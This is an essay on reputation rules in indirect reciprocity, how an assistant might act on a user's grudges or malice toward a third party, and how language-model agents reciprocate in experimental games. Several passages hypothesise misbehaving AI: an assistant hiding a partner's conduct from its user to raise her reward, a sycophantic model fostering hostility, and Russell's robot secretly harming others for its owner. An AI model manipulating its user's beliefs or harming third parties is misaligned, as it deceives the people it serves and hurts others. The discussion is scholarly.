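| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

This evidence suggests that Ana neither loses nor gains a good reputation by refusing Carl. Ratings of donors who refused a bad recipient clustered around the middle, so the neutral median doesn't reflect a split between approval and disapproval. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) had proposed a similar rule, under which dealings with a bad recipient leave the donor's reputation unchanged. Yamamoto's participants, however, gave donors credit for helping a bad recipient.

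Observers who infer a person's character from their actions would show this pattern without any special rule for justified refusals. If both kind and unkind people would refuse Carl, Ana's refusal is no evidence of whether she is kind. Only an unusually kind person would help him, so helping him is strong evidence of kindness. Levine's model and the belief model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues both allow such inferences. However, the neutral ratings may just mean that people didn't know what to think, a possibility that Yamamoto and colleagues leave open.

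*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 604 people in Japan rated donors from 0 to 100. Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than those who refused a bad one. Among donors who helped, the recipient's reputation changed ratings by only about 4 points. But when asked whether they would donate to these people themselves, participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, the reverse of their ratings. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this, and no real money was at stake. Still, an assessment rule learned by asking Ana to rate people may not predict how she acts.

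Earlier experiments that Tateishi and Imada review suggest that people differ in which rule they use. In one, participants could pay a little to learn the reasons behind a person's acts, and about twice as many responded only to the acts as used both the acts and the reasons. Several others found that reasons matter mainly when the person has refused. People probably rely on acts when a game gives them a lot to track, and make allowances for a refusal when they can easily see who was refused.

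### When opinions differ

The leading eight depend on shared opinions. Suppose everyone uses standing, but Ben hasn't heard that Carl refuses to help people. When Ana refuses to help Carl, Ben thinks she has refused someone with a good reputation, so he thinks worse of her. If Ben then refuses to help Ana, people who still think well of her will think worse of him.

Under stern judging, mistakes like this eventually destroy all agreement. Let *a* be the probability that two observers agree about a recipient, and *m* the probability that they perceive the donor's act the same way. They reach the same verdict on the donor if they agree on both points or disagree on both, so the probability that they agree about the donor is

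$$a' = a\,m + (1-a)(1-m)$$

If each observer misperceives 1 act in 20, *m*, the probability that two observers perceive an act the same way, is 0.905. Observers who start in full agreement agree on about 90.5% of people after everyone has been a donor once, about 83% after twice and 56% after ten times. Agreement approaches 50%, the level expected by chance. Under image scoring, agreement stays at 90.5% because the recipient's reputation doesn't matter.

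Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated this problem for all the leading eight strategies and found that most of them stopped being stable. Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, describes the simulations. Each player followed one of the eight, always helped, or always refused, and tended to copy whoever was earning more. Players missed 10% of events and misperceived 5% of those they saw. Only three of the eight survived competition with the unconditional strategies, and even then cooperation typically stayed below 70%.

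Graded reputations reduce the damage. When Schmid and colleagues replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with a running score and a threshold, a single mistake rarely changed anyone's verdict, and four of the eight kept cooperation above 75% even with 10% noise. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* shows that a suitably designed institution can also sustain high cooperation by broadcasting its assessments, under any of the four rules in the first table.

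### Groups of three or more

Many favors benefit several people at once, some with good reputations and some with bad ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to groups, mainly groups of three. Each person can contribute 1 to a pool, which the game multiplies by a factor *R* and divides equally.

An assessment rule now has 12 cases to label, because the other two people can both be good, both be bad, or be one of each. When *R* was 2, Wei and colleagues found 656 stable combinations of rules that supported cooperation. When they lowered *R* to 1.1, which makes cooperation less worthwhile, only 128 remained. In all 128, people contribute if the other two are both good, and a person with a good reputation withholds if exactly one of the other two is bad. Wei and colleagues summarize this as "all good, help; one bad, halt."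 These requirements determine the labels for five of the 12 cases, and the other seven can each be labeled good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

Under 12 of these combinations, cooperation also has a tipping point, unlike in the theory of pairs. If too few people have good reputations, those with bad reputations rarely or never get the chance to improve them, and almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation.

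Wei and colleagues derive which rules would be stable but don't test whether people follow them. If Ana followed the halting rule, an observer could easily misread her. Suppose she is in a group with Ben and Carl and *R* is 2. Contributing costs her a net 1/3 and gives each man 2/3. She puts a weight of 2/3 on Ben's payoff and zero on Carl's, so contributing is worth 0.11 more to her than withholding, and she should contribute 56% of the time. Under the halting rule, she would withhold. An observer who assumed that she simply adds up her regard for each person would conclude that she cares less about Ben than she does, or that she wishes Carl harm.

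### Recovering the assessment rule

An observer who wants to infer Ana's values from how she treats strangers has to estimate her assessment rule as well as her weights. In the simplest case, that means four numbers: her weight on people with good names, her weight on people with bad names, and two probabilities that describe how she assesses dealings with recipients who have bad names.

Her choices can reveal all four if the strangers' histories vary enough. Suppose she helps 9 in 10 of those who helped a good person and 1 in 10 of those who refused one. These rates give weights of two thirds and zero. If she also helps half of those who refused a bad person, a chance *q* that such a refusal earns a good name satisfies

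$$0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.5$$

and *q* is one half. But she might instead regard all these people as neutral and give each a weight of one third. Repeated choices about the same person would distinguish the two explanations. If she has made up her mind about each person, she will make the same choice twice in a row 82% of the time, compared with 50% if she is neutral.

The calculation assumes that the observer knows whom Ana considers bad, and her view of each recipient depends on her view of earlier events. This complicates the earlier approach of running one copy of a reward machine per partner. Under standing or stern judging, the effect of Carl's refusal on Ana's view of him depends on whether she considers the person he refused good or bad, so the copies have to share information.

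The observer also has to know what Ana had heard about each stranger. Suppose that, apart from her usual 1 in 10 lapses, she never helps strangers she knows have refused a good person, but she has heard about only half of the refusals in the observer's records. She helps the other refusers 9 times in 10, so overall she helps half of the people who refused. An observer who assumed she knew about every refusal would infer that she places a weight of one third on refusers instead of zero, and would wrongly conclude that she had forgiven them. Published ratings make it easier to tell what she had heard, provided the observer knows which ones she read.

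### Language models as judges of conduct

Someone has to label the conduct in Ana's records, and a language model could do this cheaply. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested which assessment rules such models use. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing a recipient, along with the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and had the model call the donor good or bad. The descriptions varied in wording, in what the recipient needed, and in the gender and cultural background that the names suggested.

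Except for Llama 2 7B, an early small model, the models generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. They disagreed about bad recipients. Most fell between image scoring and standing, and in most model families the newer and larger versions were closer to standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, while Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule. Nearly all the models' verdicts also varied somewhat with the names, and the context made a larger difference.

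Pires and colleagues then simulated populations in which everyone adopts one model's verdicts. With public reputations, people cooperated about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. With private reputations, Llama 3.3 70B's rule led to almost no cooperation, and rules close to image scoring held up best. The assumption that people would adopt a model's verdicts completely is strong, so these figures show how large the effect could be more than how large it is likely to be.

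Instructions also changed the models' judgments. When Pires and colleagues told models that the goal was to maximize cooperation, the models shifted toward image scoring, although the standing norm supports more cooperation when reputations are public. In the three-person game, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged much like image scorers by default. After receiving background on which norms sustain cooperation, both models more often approved of refusing bad companions, but they did so only occasionally when just one of the two companions was bad. Newer models may judge differently, so anyone using one to label conduct needs to test that model.

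If the model judges reputations by a different rule than Ana does, the learner would infer her values incorrectly. Suppose Ana uses standing, and a quarter of the strangers with a refusal on their record had refused someone bad. She helps those strangers 9 times in 10 and the rest 1 time in 10. A model that uses image scoring labels all of them bad, so the learner finds that Ana helps 30% of "bad" people. That implies a weight of about 0.20 on them, although her true weight on people she considers bad is zero. The learner would also predict poorly in a community where most refusals are justified, because it would expect her to turn away people she would help. The learner can avoid this mistake if the model records only who refused whom and what was known about the recipient, and the learner estimates from Ana's choices which refusals she holds against people.

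## Which conditional preferences an assistant should act on

Suppose a learner correctly infers that Ana values Carl's gains less than she used to, or that she now wants him to lose. Her assistant still has to decide whether it should help her get what she wants.

Ana might want any of four things. One is to withhold a favor, which saves her 1 and denies Carl a gain of 3. She will want this whenever her weight on him is below one third, so she can refuse him and still care about him a little.

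She might instead want to end an arrangement in which she and Carl help each other. If Carl has stopped doing his part, this is the same choice as withholding a favor. If he still does his part and she is angry about something else, they each lose 2 a round when she ends the arrangement. She would want that for its own sake only if her weight on him were below −1.

She might also want to pay 1 to take 3 from him as a deterrent, even if she bears him no ill will. If the punishment would prevent an offense that would cost her 2 at their next meeting, it is worthwhile when the chance of meeting again is above one half.

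Or she might want to hurt him for the satisfaction of it. The act could be the same as the deterrent punishment, but nothing comes back to her later, so she would pay 1 to take 3 from him only if her weight on him were below −1/3. (The average student in Zurich kept a positive weight even on an unkind partner.)

An assistant changes these calculations by making it easier to harm someone. In one of the earlier fits, Ana's weight on Carl was −0.03, which hardly matters when she has to give up 1 to hurt him. But an assistant could write a damaging complaint about him while she gives up perhaps 0.05. If the complaint took 3 from Carl, it would be worth 0.09 to Ana at that weight, and an assistant that took the estimate literally would send it, even though her apparent ill will might be entirely estimation error.

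### Whose preferences count

The case for deferring to Ana is that the assistant's job is to satisfy its user's preferences, and that her regard for other people is one of those preferences, as much her own as her taste in food. On this view, the assistant should do all four things if she wants them.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, illustrates where this leads with Robbie, a robot loyal only to his owner, Harriet. When a meeting clashes with her anniversary dinner, he delays the plane of the person she is due to meet. If Harriet is indifferent to others, Robbie ignores a passerby having a heart attack because her ice cream might melt, which shows that withholding help can also be wrong. If she is sadistic, he looks for ways to hurt people and reports back so that she can enjoy it. Russell doubts that the law could contain such a machine. Making Harriet liable would give Robbie a reason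 to hide what he does, and he would keep finding legal loopholes.

Russell draws on the economist John Harsanyi, who held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person. Harsanyi meant the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and had a clear head. But he excluded some preferences even if they pass this test. He argued that our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. He therefore gave no weight to preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng goes further and would exclude all concern for others, kind or malicious, from social evaluation.

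Harsanyi asked what a society should maximize, whereas Ana's assistant works for Ana. It may have duties to her that goodwill alone wouldn't create, as a lawyer has to a client. But working for someone doesn't normally oblige a person to hurt a third party for the client's pleasure, so Harsanyi's conclusion about malice still holds for the assistant.

His exclusion of resentment is harder to apply. Suppose Ana's weight on Carl was two thirds until he refused her and resentment reduced it to zero. If the assistant removes the resentment, the weight goes back to two thirds and the assistant starts doing Carl favors that Ana doesn't want to do. A milder rule would only raise negative weights to zero. *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), a set of slides by Russell, proposes to "zero out" negative altruism, by which he means pleasure in other people's losses.

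In the book, Russell recommends only a "(cautious) thumb on the scales," partly because envy is hard to separate from a lack of caring. Suppose Alice cares about Bob's well-being with weight *C* and envies any lead he has over her with weight *E*. Her utility is

$$U_A = x_A + C\,x_B - E\,(x_B - x_A) = (1+E)\,x_A + (C-E)\,x_B$$

If *C* is 0.6 and *E* is 0.2, she acts exactly like someone with no envy and a welfare weight of 0.4/1.2, or one third, so an observer can't tell from her choices how much envy to remove. Resentment of a partner's conduct is easier to measure, since the observer can compare her choices before and after the offense. But the milder rule seems better for a personal assistant, because people are usually allowed to stop being generous without justifying it.

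Russell also thinks that a machine has to consider everyone's preferences, and he discusses one that adds them up. That machine would override Ana and spend her resources on Carl even if she felt no malice toward him, because helping him raises their total by 2. An assistant can ignore malice without also counting everyone's preferences equally.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that preferences come from personal values and social norms and change over time, so they don't give an assistant one coherent thing to satisfy, and that some preferences are not acceptable. They think an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that a preference shown in one context holds in another, and it puts the user's values ahead of a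 passing request. It also respects other people, so it might dissuade a user who wishes harm out of anger, and it might refuse to harm someone directly. Developers set similar rules. In the ones quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic compares the model to a contractor who won't violate safety codes that protect others.

The table applies these views to Ana. In the first three columns, her weight on Carl has fallen from two thirds to zero, he has stopped doing his part, and she will probably meet him again. In the last column, her weight on him is below −1/3.

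| What the assistant does | Withhold a favor | End the arrangement | Punish to deter | Harm for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever Ana prefers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removes resentment from her weight | No | No | No | No |
| Raises negative weights to zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adds up both people's preferences, ignoring malice | No | No | No | No |
| Follows the norms of its role | Usually | Usually | Depends on the norms | Dissuades or refuses |

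The "no" entries under deterrence depend on the stakes. With a weight of two thirds on Carl, taking 3 from him counts as a loss of 2 to Ana, which outweighs what she saves. A more serious threat could reverse that. The role-based view gives the vaguest answers, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society will have to set the standards collectively. But it is the only one of the five views that gives the assistant an option besides complying or refusing.

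### Deterrence without malice

One objection to removing ill will is that Carl could then exploit Ana. Suppose he gains 2 by breaking a deal with her, and her punishment would take 3 from him. Breaking the deal is worth it to him unless he thinks the chance of punishment is above two thirds. If he learns that her assistant never retaliates, he will break any deal when he gains by doing so.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, consider this objection for AI systems that bargain with one another. They define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. Their definition includes vengefulness but not punishment for instrumental reasons. They accept that an AI system aligned with human values might get worse deals if others saw it as less spiteful. But they expect the effect to be small, because others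 may not know what shapes the system's preferences, or may already have committed themselves to a course of action. Spite also makes destructive conflict more tempting. If each side loses 2 in a fight, the result counts as a loss of only 1 for an agent that gives the other side's payoff a weight of −0.5. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

Another, more direct reply is that the chance of punishment deters Carl, and the assistant can make that chance high without enjoying his loss, by announcing a penalty and collecting it. Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, defends this kind of policy on moral grounds. He regards punishment as, at its core, a practice of threats made in self-protection, and argues that if people may protect themselves by making a threat, carrying it out doesn't violate the offender's rights. Cogley,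 in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, refers to Quinn's "auto-retaliator" argument, and an assistant with standing orders to penalize anyone who breaks a deal would be close to such a device.

The step from threat to punishment is open to dispute. Farrell (1990), in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, doesn't find it obvious that warning someone helps to justify harming them once they have ignored the warning. By then the harm can't prevent the offense. Quinn himself thinks that punishing someone solely to deter others would wrongly use that person as a means. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, disagrees. Their disagreement matters if Ana's assistant is considering whether to punish Carl so that strangers will treat her well.

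Another difficulty is that Carl may not believe the threat. He can work out that at their last meeting, Ana would lose 1 by punishing him and gain nothing. He would have more to fear if Ana had a weight of −0.5, because she would then gain 1.5 from his loss and punish him even at that meeting. Frank (1987) argues in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that people can benefit from tastes that bind them to acts they will later find unattractive. The benefit depends on others knowing about these tastes, as when people trust someone who is known to blush when lying. Collins (2012), summarizing Frank's later book in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that anger makes threats believable in the same way, because it makes people punish cheats no matter how much they lose by doing so.

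People do act on anger even when it can't deter anyone. In an experiment reported in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), between 30% and 40% of responders rejected an unfair offer even though rejecting it cost them money and left the proposer's share unchanged. About as many rejected it when the proposer would never find out. The result supports the idea that anger works as a commitment. An assistant that copied people would inherit this tendency to give up money without influencing anyone.

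Delegation can weaken a threat further. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that responders in an ultimatum game ended up with less when they used a delegate whose actions the proposer couldn't observe in advance, because proposers expected the delegate to accept lower offers. Carl may expect the same of Ana's assistant, although people might see software differently from a human delegate.

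These findings show that a threat needs backing, but something other than malice can provide it. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which players could make credible commitments before an ultimatum game. Responders took advantage of this, though less than theory predicts. Ana could similarly use a contract with a penalty clause, or give her assistant an instruction that she can't withdraw. Malice deters Carl only if he knows about it, and if he can learn that the assistant is malicious, he can probably also learn that a rule binds it. The rule also has the advantage of limiting the punishment.

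Binding rules have their own risk, because Ana can't call off the penalty if Carl turns out to have a good excuse. A successful threat also doesn't show that the penalty is reasonable. Macé and colleagues point out that if training settles on cooperation backed by grim trigger, the agents never carry out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. They also consider telling spite from the punishment a designer wants to be an unsolved problem. For now, an assistant could reasonably collect a penalty that Carl had agreed to, but it should get Ana's explicit permission before doing anything harsher.

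### Anger, old grudges and false reports

Ana may not stand by even a preference to withhold favors. Russell describes a frustrated Harriet who slaps ten-year-old Alice and immediately regrets it. Robbie should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control, not to a wish to see Alice suffer. But Robbie can still learn from the anger. If Harriet is angry because Alice won't do her homework, Harriet probably cares how Alice does at school. Similarly, Ana's fury at Carl may show how much she valued his help.

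An assistant could therefore hold an angry message for an hour, tell Ana about the delay, and let her send it sooner if she insists. But reflection won't remove every hostile wish. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, cites Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming others. If Ana calmly confirms that she wants Carl to suffer, the assistant has to refuse for a reason other than confusion on her part.

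Old grudges raise the question of whether an assistant should act on Ana's past preferences or her current ones. Suppose her weight on Carl falls to zero after he refuses her, then drifts back toward two thirds, closing half the gap every six months. After six months it reaches one third, and from then on she would rather help him than not. An assistant with a perfect record of the refusal could keep using the zero weight and turn Carl away long after Ana would have helped him. It would also get no new evidence of how she feels, because she would no longer be making the choices herself.

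The assistant might also try to influence Ana's grudges. Under the two-node reward machine, she gets more reward from partners in good standing, so an assistant that maximized her total reward could increase it by hiding Carl's refusals from her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that, in general, a system that adds up rewards across contexts has an incentive to steer its user into the contexts with the highest rewards. They suggest building systems that have no preference between sequences of contexts, though they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

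A grudge can also rest on something that never happened. De Font-Reaulx asks, but does not answer, whether an AI should help someone smoke if they wrongly believe that smoking is nearly harmless and would not smoke without that belief. In Carl's case, the mistake would harm someone other than the person who made it. *TrustMI* (2026), a paper on how far assistants trust their users, lists requests in which a third party bears the consequences and the assistant has only the user's account. Examples include a complaint to a landlord about a neighbor and an escalation email based on what the user says a supplier promised.

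Ana's own values imply that some of these requests need better evidence than others. Let *q* be the probability that Carl really did refuse her without an excuse, and suppose her weight on him should be zero if he did and two thirds if he didn't. Helping him is then worth 2(1 − *q*) − 1 more to her than refusing, so she should withhold the favor if *q* is above one half. Punishing him costs her 1, saves her 2 later if he is guilty and they are sure to meet again, and does harm that she would count as 2 if he is innocent. It is worthwhile only if

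$$2q - 1 - 2(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \tfrac{3}{4}$$

A wrongly withheld favor is also easier to make up for than a wrongly damaged reputation.

### What the assistant could ask

Ana's past choices leave most of these points open, but she could settle many of them in a minute. In Russell's slides, a machine that is uncertain about a person's preferences asks questions, seeks permission and defers to the person. For Carl, a few questions would help a lot.

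| Question for Ana | What her answer helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Should I stop doing Carl favors, or do you want him to be worse off? | Whether her weight on him is low or negative |
| Would you still want this if he never learned of it and you never met again? | Whether she wants deterrence or satisfaction |
| Did you see what he did, or did someone tell you? | How far to trust the accusation |
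| What could he do to put it right, and when should I ask you again? | How the grudge ends |

Ana may state a more reciprocal rule than she follows. This discrepancy matters less here than when predicting her behavior, because the assistant is trying to determine what she authorizes. Her permission can release the assistant from doing Carl favors, but it can't make harming him for pleasure acceptable.

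How the assistant asks also matters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked with an AI model about a personal conflict for eight rounds. A model that took their side left them less inclined to act prosocially than one instructed to treat them as in the wrong. The experiment doesn't show how a neutral model would have affected them. Still, an assistant that agrees with Ana about Carl before asking what she wants may be creating some of the hostility it then records.

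Ana can also answer through her actions, if she knows that the assistant is learning from them. In an example from Russell's slides, a paperclip is worth 49 cents to a person and a staple 51 cents. The person makes two of one kind or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth $1.02, and one of each is worth $1.00. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, for a total of $46.92, and to one of each by making 50 more of each, for a total of $51.00. The person therefore does better by making one of each, to show that the two are worth nearly the same. Similarly, if Ana has cooled only slightly toward Carl, she might do him a small favor that she would rather skip, so that her assistant doesn't cut him off. If the assistant doesn't recognize that she is doing the favor to inform it, it will overestimate how fond she is of him.

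## How AI agents respond to other agents' past conduct

If Carl has an assistant too, Ana's assistant will mostly deal with software. Each assistant will respond to what the other has done, and its response may depend as much on its training and instructions as on its user's values.

### Agents built to reciprocate

Researchers first tried to produce reciprocity in agents that learn by trial and error. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents, called innovators, alongside imitators. An imitator lost reward whenever it was kinder or less kind than the innovator:

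$$r_{\text{extra}} = -\left(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}}\right)^2$$

An agent's niceness, *N*, is a running total of how much its actions have raised or lowered the other agent's expected future reward. Older actions count for less, so an imitator eventually stops retaliating for past harm. In one game, taking a coin of the other player's color earned a reward of 1 and reduced the other player's reward by 2. Innovators playing with imitators learned to leave more of those coins alone, because an imitator would soon respond in kind. When training continued without imitators, innovators went back to free-riding.

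Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, gave their agents, called Reciprocators, a running balance with each partner. The balance *B* rises by whatever the partner's action adds to the Reciprocator's expected return, and falls by whatever the Reciprocator's own action adds to the partner's. At each step the Reciprocator earns a bonus of

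$$B_{\text{before}} \times (\text{effect of its action on the partner's expected return})$$

The balance multiplies the partner's gains, so it works as a welfare weight. If Ben's help leaves a Reciprocator 1.5 better off than expected, its weight on his gains rises by 1.5. The weight returns to its starting value once the Reciprocator has done as much for him. Ana's regard for Ben, by contrast, doesn't disappear when she repays him. Zhou and colleagues designed the bonus to influence partners that are still learning, because such partners will do more of whatever brings them good results. The motive to reciprocate is therefore intrinsic, but the designers chose it because they expected it to benefit the agent.

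In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents that learned to reciprocate without being rewarded for reciprocity. During training, agents received random shares of one another's rewards. Each had only noisy information about who shared with whom, so an agent that couldn't tell friend from foe had to judge others by their behavior. When Baker then removed both the sharing and the uncertainty, the agents still cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a partner that always defected. In groups of three, an agent that had only watched a stranger play with others usually treated the stranger the way the stranger had treated those others.

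Baker's agents had purely selfish rewards in the test. They reciprocated out of a habit from training, where a partner's conduct had been evidence of a shared interest. An observer could easily mistake them for agents with history-dependent rewards, which the imitators and Reciprocators do have.

### Language models and fixed opponents

Language models can show some reciprocity without anyone building it in. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in 30-round prisoner's dilemmas, where each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The opponents followed fixed rules with some randomness. Generous opponents always cooperated after the model cooperated, and sometimes after it defected. Extortionate opponents cooperated just often enough to make cooperating with them worthwhile.

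| Model | Extra cooperation with generous opponents | Fall in cooperation after a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 53 points | 93 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −12 | −28 |

The last column compares how often each model cooperated after mutual cooperation and after a round in which only the opponent defected. Experienced human players cooperate 64 points less in the second case. Qwen's cooperation fell by more than that, while Llama cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

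Jung and colleagues treat low scores as a weakness because such models are easy to exploit, but cooperating with an exploitative opponent can earn more than retaliating. An agent that always cooperates with the harsher extortionist earns about 1.9 points a round, while the extortionist earns about 3.7. Mutual defection, where the reasoning models mostly ended up, earns each agent only 1. Retaliating against an opponent that can't change its rule just loses points. It makes more sense if the opponent can learn, or if others are watching.

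Defecting against generous opponents was a mistake that lost points. Qwen calculated in its written reasoning that if the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, so defecting is always better. This treats *p* as fixed, but the opponent's next move depended on Qwen's last one. Always defecting against the more generous opponent earns about 2.2 points a round, while always cooperating earns 3. Jung and colleagues then added a sentence telling the models that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen's extra cooperation with generous opponents rose from 53 to 80 points, while Llama's behavior hardly changed. An observer who fitted welfare weights to Qwen's play before and after would conclude that the added sentence had changed how much Qwen valued its partners' gains.

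Jung and colleagues also ran single rounds against strangers with a public score. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more. Telling the models that their own choices would be public raised cooperation by only 12 and 4 points, respectively. Among people in the Zurich helping game, having a public score doubled the rate of helping. The games differ, but these models seem to respond more to a partner's reputation than to their own. In one suspicious exception, when nobody would find out, the reasoning models sometimes defected more on strangers with a perfect score than on those just below it.

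Later studies used larger or newer models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models from several families and generations cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation, played generously or showed positive emotion. The models could also use unlabeled facial expressions to judge a partner's intentions. A partner's regret suggests good intentions if it follows exploiting someone, but bad intentions if it follows missing a chance to do so. A record of acts alone would therefore leave out information the models use.

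AI agents are still poor substitutes for people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), each of 12 models either cooperated far more than the 20% to 50% reported for people in prisoner's dilemma studies or did not cooperate at all. Only one of the 12 reproduced the usual decline in contributions to a public good, although a simple conditional-cooperator rule reproduces it well. By default, an assistant is therefore unlikely to reciprocate as Ana would.

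A model that cooperates well in one game may do worse than another model in a different game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports the average payoffs of groups made up of copies of one model. In a weakest-link game, where the lowest contribution limits everyone, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5.00 and groups of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62. In a game that needed a volunteer, the Claude groups averaged −1.39 and the GPT-5.2 groups averaged −0.73.

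### Gossip among selfish agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, instructed agents to maximize their own long-term payoffs in a donation game. No two agents met twice, so none could repay a favor directly. When recipients could not post messages about donors, six of the eight models never donated, while GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. When each recipient could post a public message about the donor, every model donated more, at rates from 60% to 100%. These rates are averages over five runs per model, and some varied widely between runs.

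Zhu and colleagues prove that selfish agents can sustain cooperation this way if the discount factor is at least the cost of a donation divided by its benefit. For Ana's payoffs that is one third, the same threshold as for grim trigger with Ben. The models roughly followed this theory. Donations generally fell when future payoffs counted for less, and in games with a known end the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip. Their refusal is good evidence that their reciprocity was strategic, as instructed. Some chat models kept donating when it was no longer in their self-interest.

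The wording of the messages also affected cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even with that information, several models did worse than with written messages, probably because a digit can't convey what the witness disapproved of.

### What developers tell their models

Developers use the term "principals" for the people or companies whose instructions a model should act on. Ana is one of her assistant's principals, but Carl's assistant is not.

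*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Claude should be courteous to AI agents that aren't its principals "if they maintain basic courtesy also," a rule quoted in the post *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*. Claude doesn't have to follow these agents' instructions, and it should use context to decide how to treat them. Trust in principals is also conditional. Claude may be more cautious with an operator (a business that builds on the model) whose intentions are clearly harmful. In the version online in late November 2026, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude but acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match that vision.

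OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes the first version's rule that a model treats instructions in quoted text or tool output as information. This rule would apply to a message that reached Ana's assistant through a tool, however well Carl's assistant had behaved. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the treatment of outside instructions has probably not changed much.

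Keeping obedience independent of conduct makes sense because, if a good record could earn Carl's assistant the right to give orders, an attacker would only need to behave well for a while to gain that right. But how much Carl's gains should count for Ana, and how far to believe his assistant's promises, depend on Ana and on the record, not on these rules.

### Negotiating with Carl's assistant

Suppose Ana and Carl rent neighboring workshops. Carl's assistant asks whether Ana can take in a delivery, which would cost her 1 and be worth 3 to Carl, and it can offer a payment *p*. If Ana's weight on Carl is *w*, and below 1, the deal is worth making when

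$$(p - 1) + w(3 - p) \ge 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \frac{1 - 3w}{1 - w}$$

If Ana puts a weight of one third or more on Carl's payoff, she should make the delivery for nothing. If the weight is zero, she should ask for at least 1, and if it is −1/3, at least 1.50. Her lowest price stays below 3, the delivery's value to Carl, however negative the weight is. So if Ana's regard for Carl falls, her assistant can charge for a delivery it would have made for free and keep dealing with Carl's assistant.

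Ana's assistant has a log of eight earlier deals with Carl's side, which kept five. Twice Carl's assistant double-booked a slot, and most recently Carl told it to back out because something better had come up. Ana's regard for Carl should depend on what he chose to do, so of the three failures, only the last should affect it. All three matter for predicting whether his side will keep the next deal, because that also depends on his software.

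The assistant should keep these two records separately. For reliability, it could use the beta reputation system, which estimates the chance of good conduct as (kept deals + 1) / (all deals + 2), or 6/10 here. If Ana has no regard for Carl, a price of 1 is enough when he pays in advance, but she needs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, if he would pay only after the delivery.

An agent may record how much it trusts others but fail to use that record. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts this reputation system to language models that negotiate in groups over several games. Agents that tracked trust identified a hidden adversary within a few games, but they didn't make full use of that knowledge when making agreements. Ana's assistant might log Carl's broken deals correctly and still offer him the usual terms.

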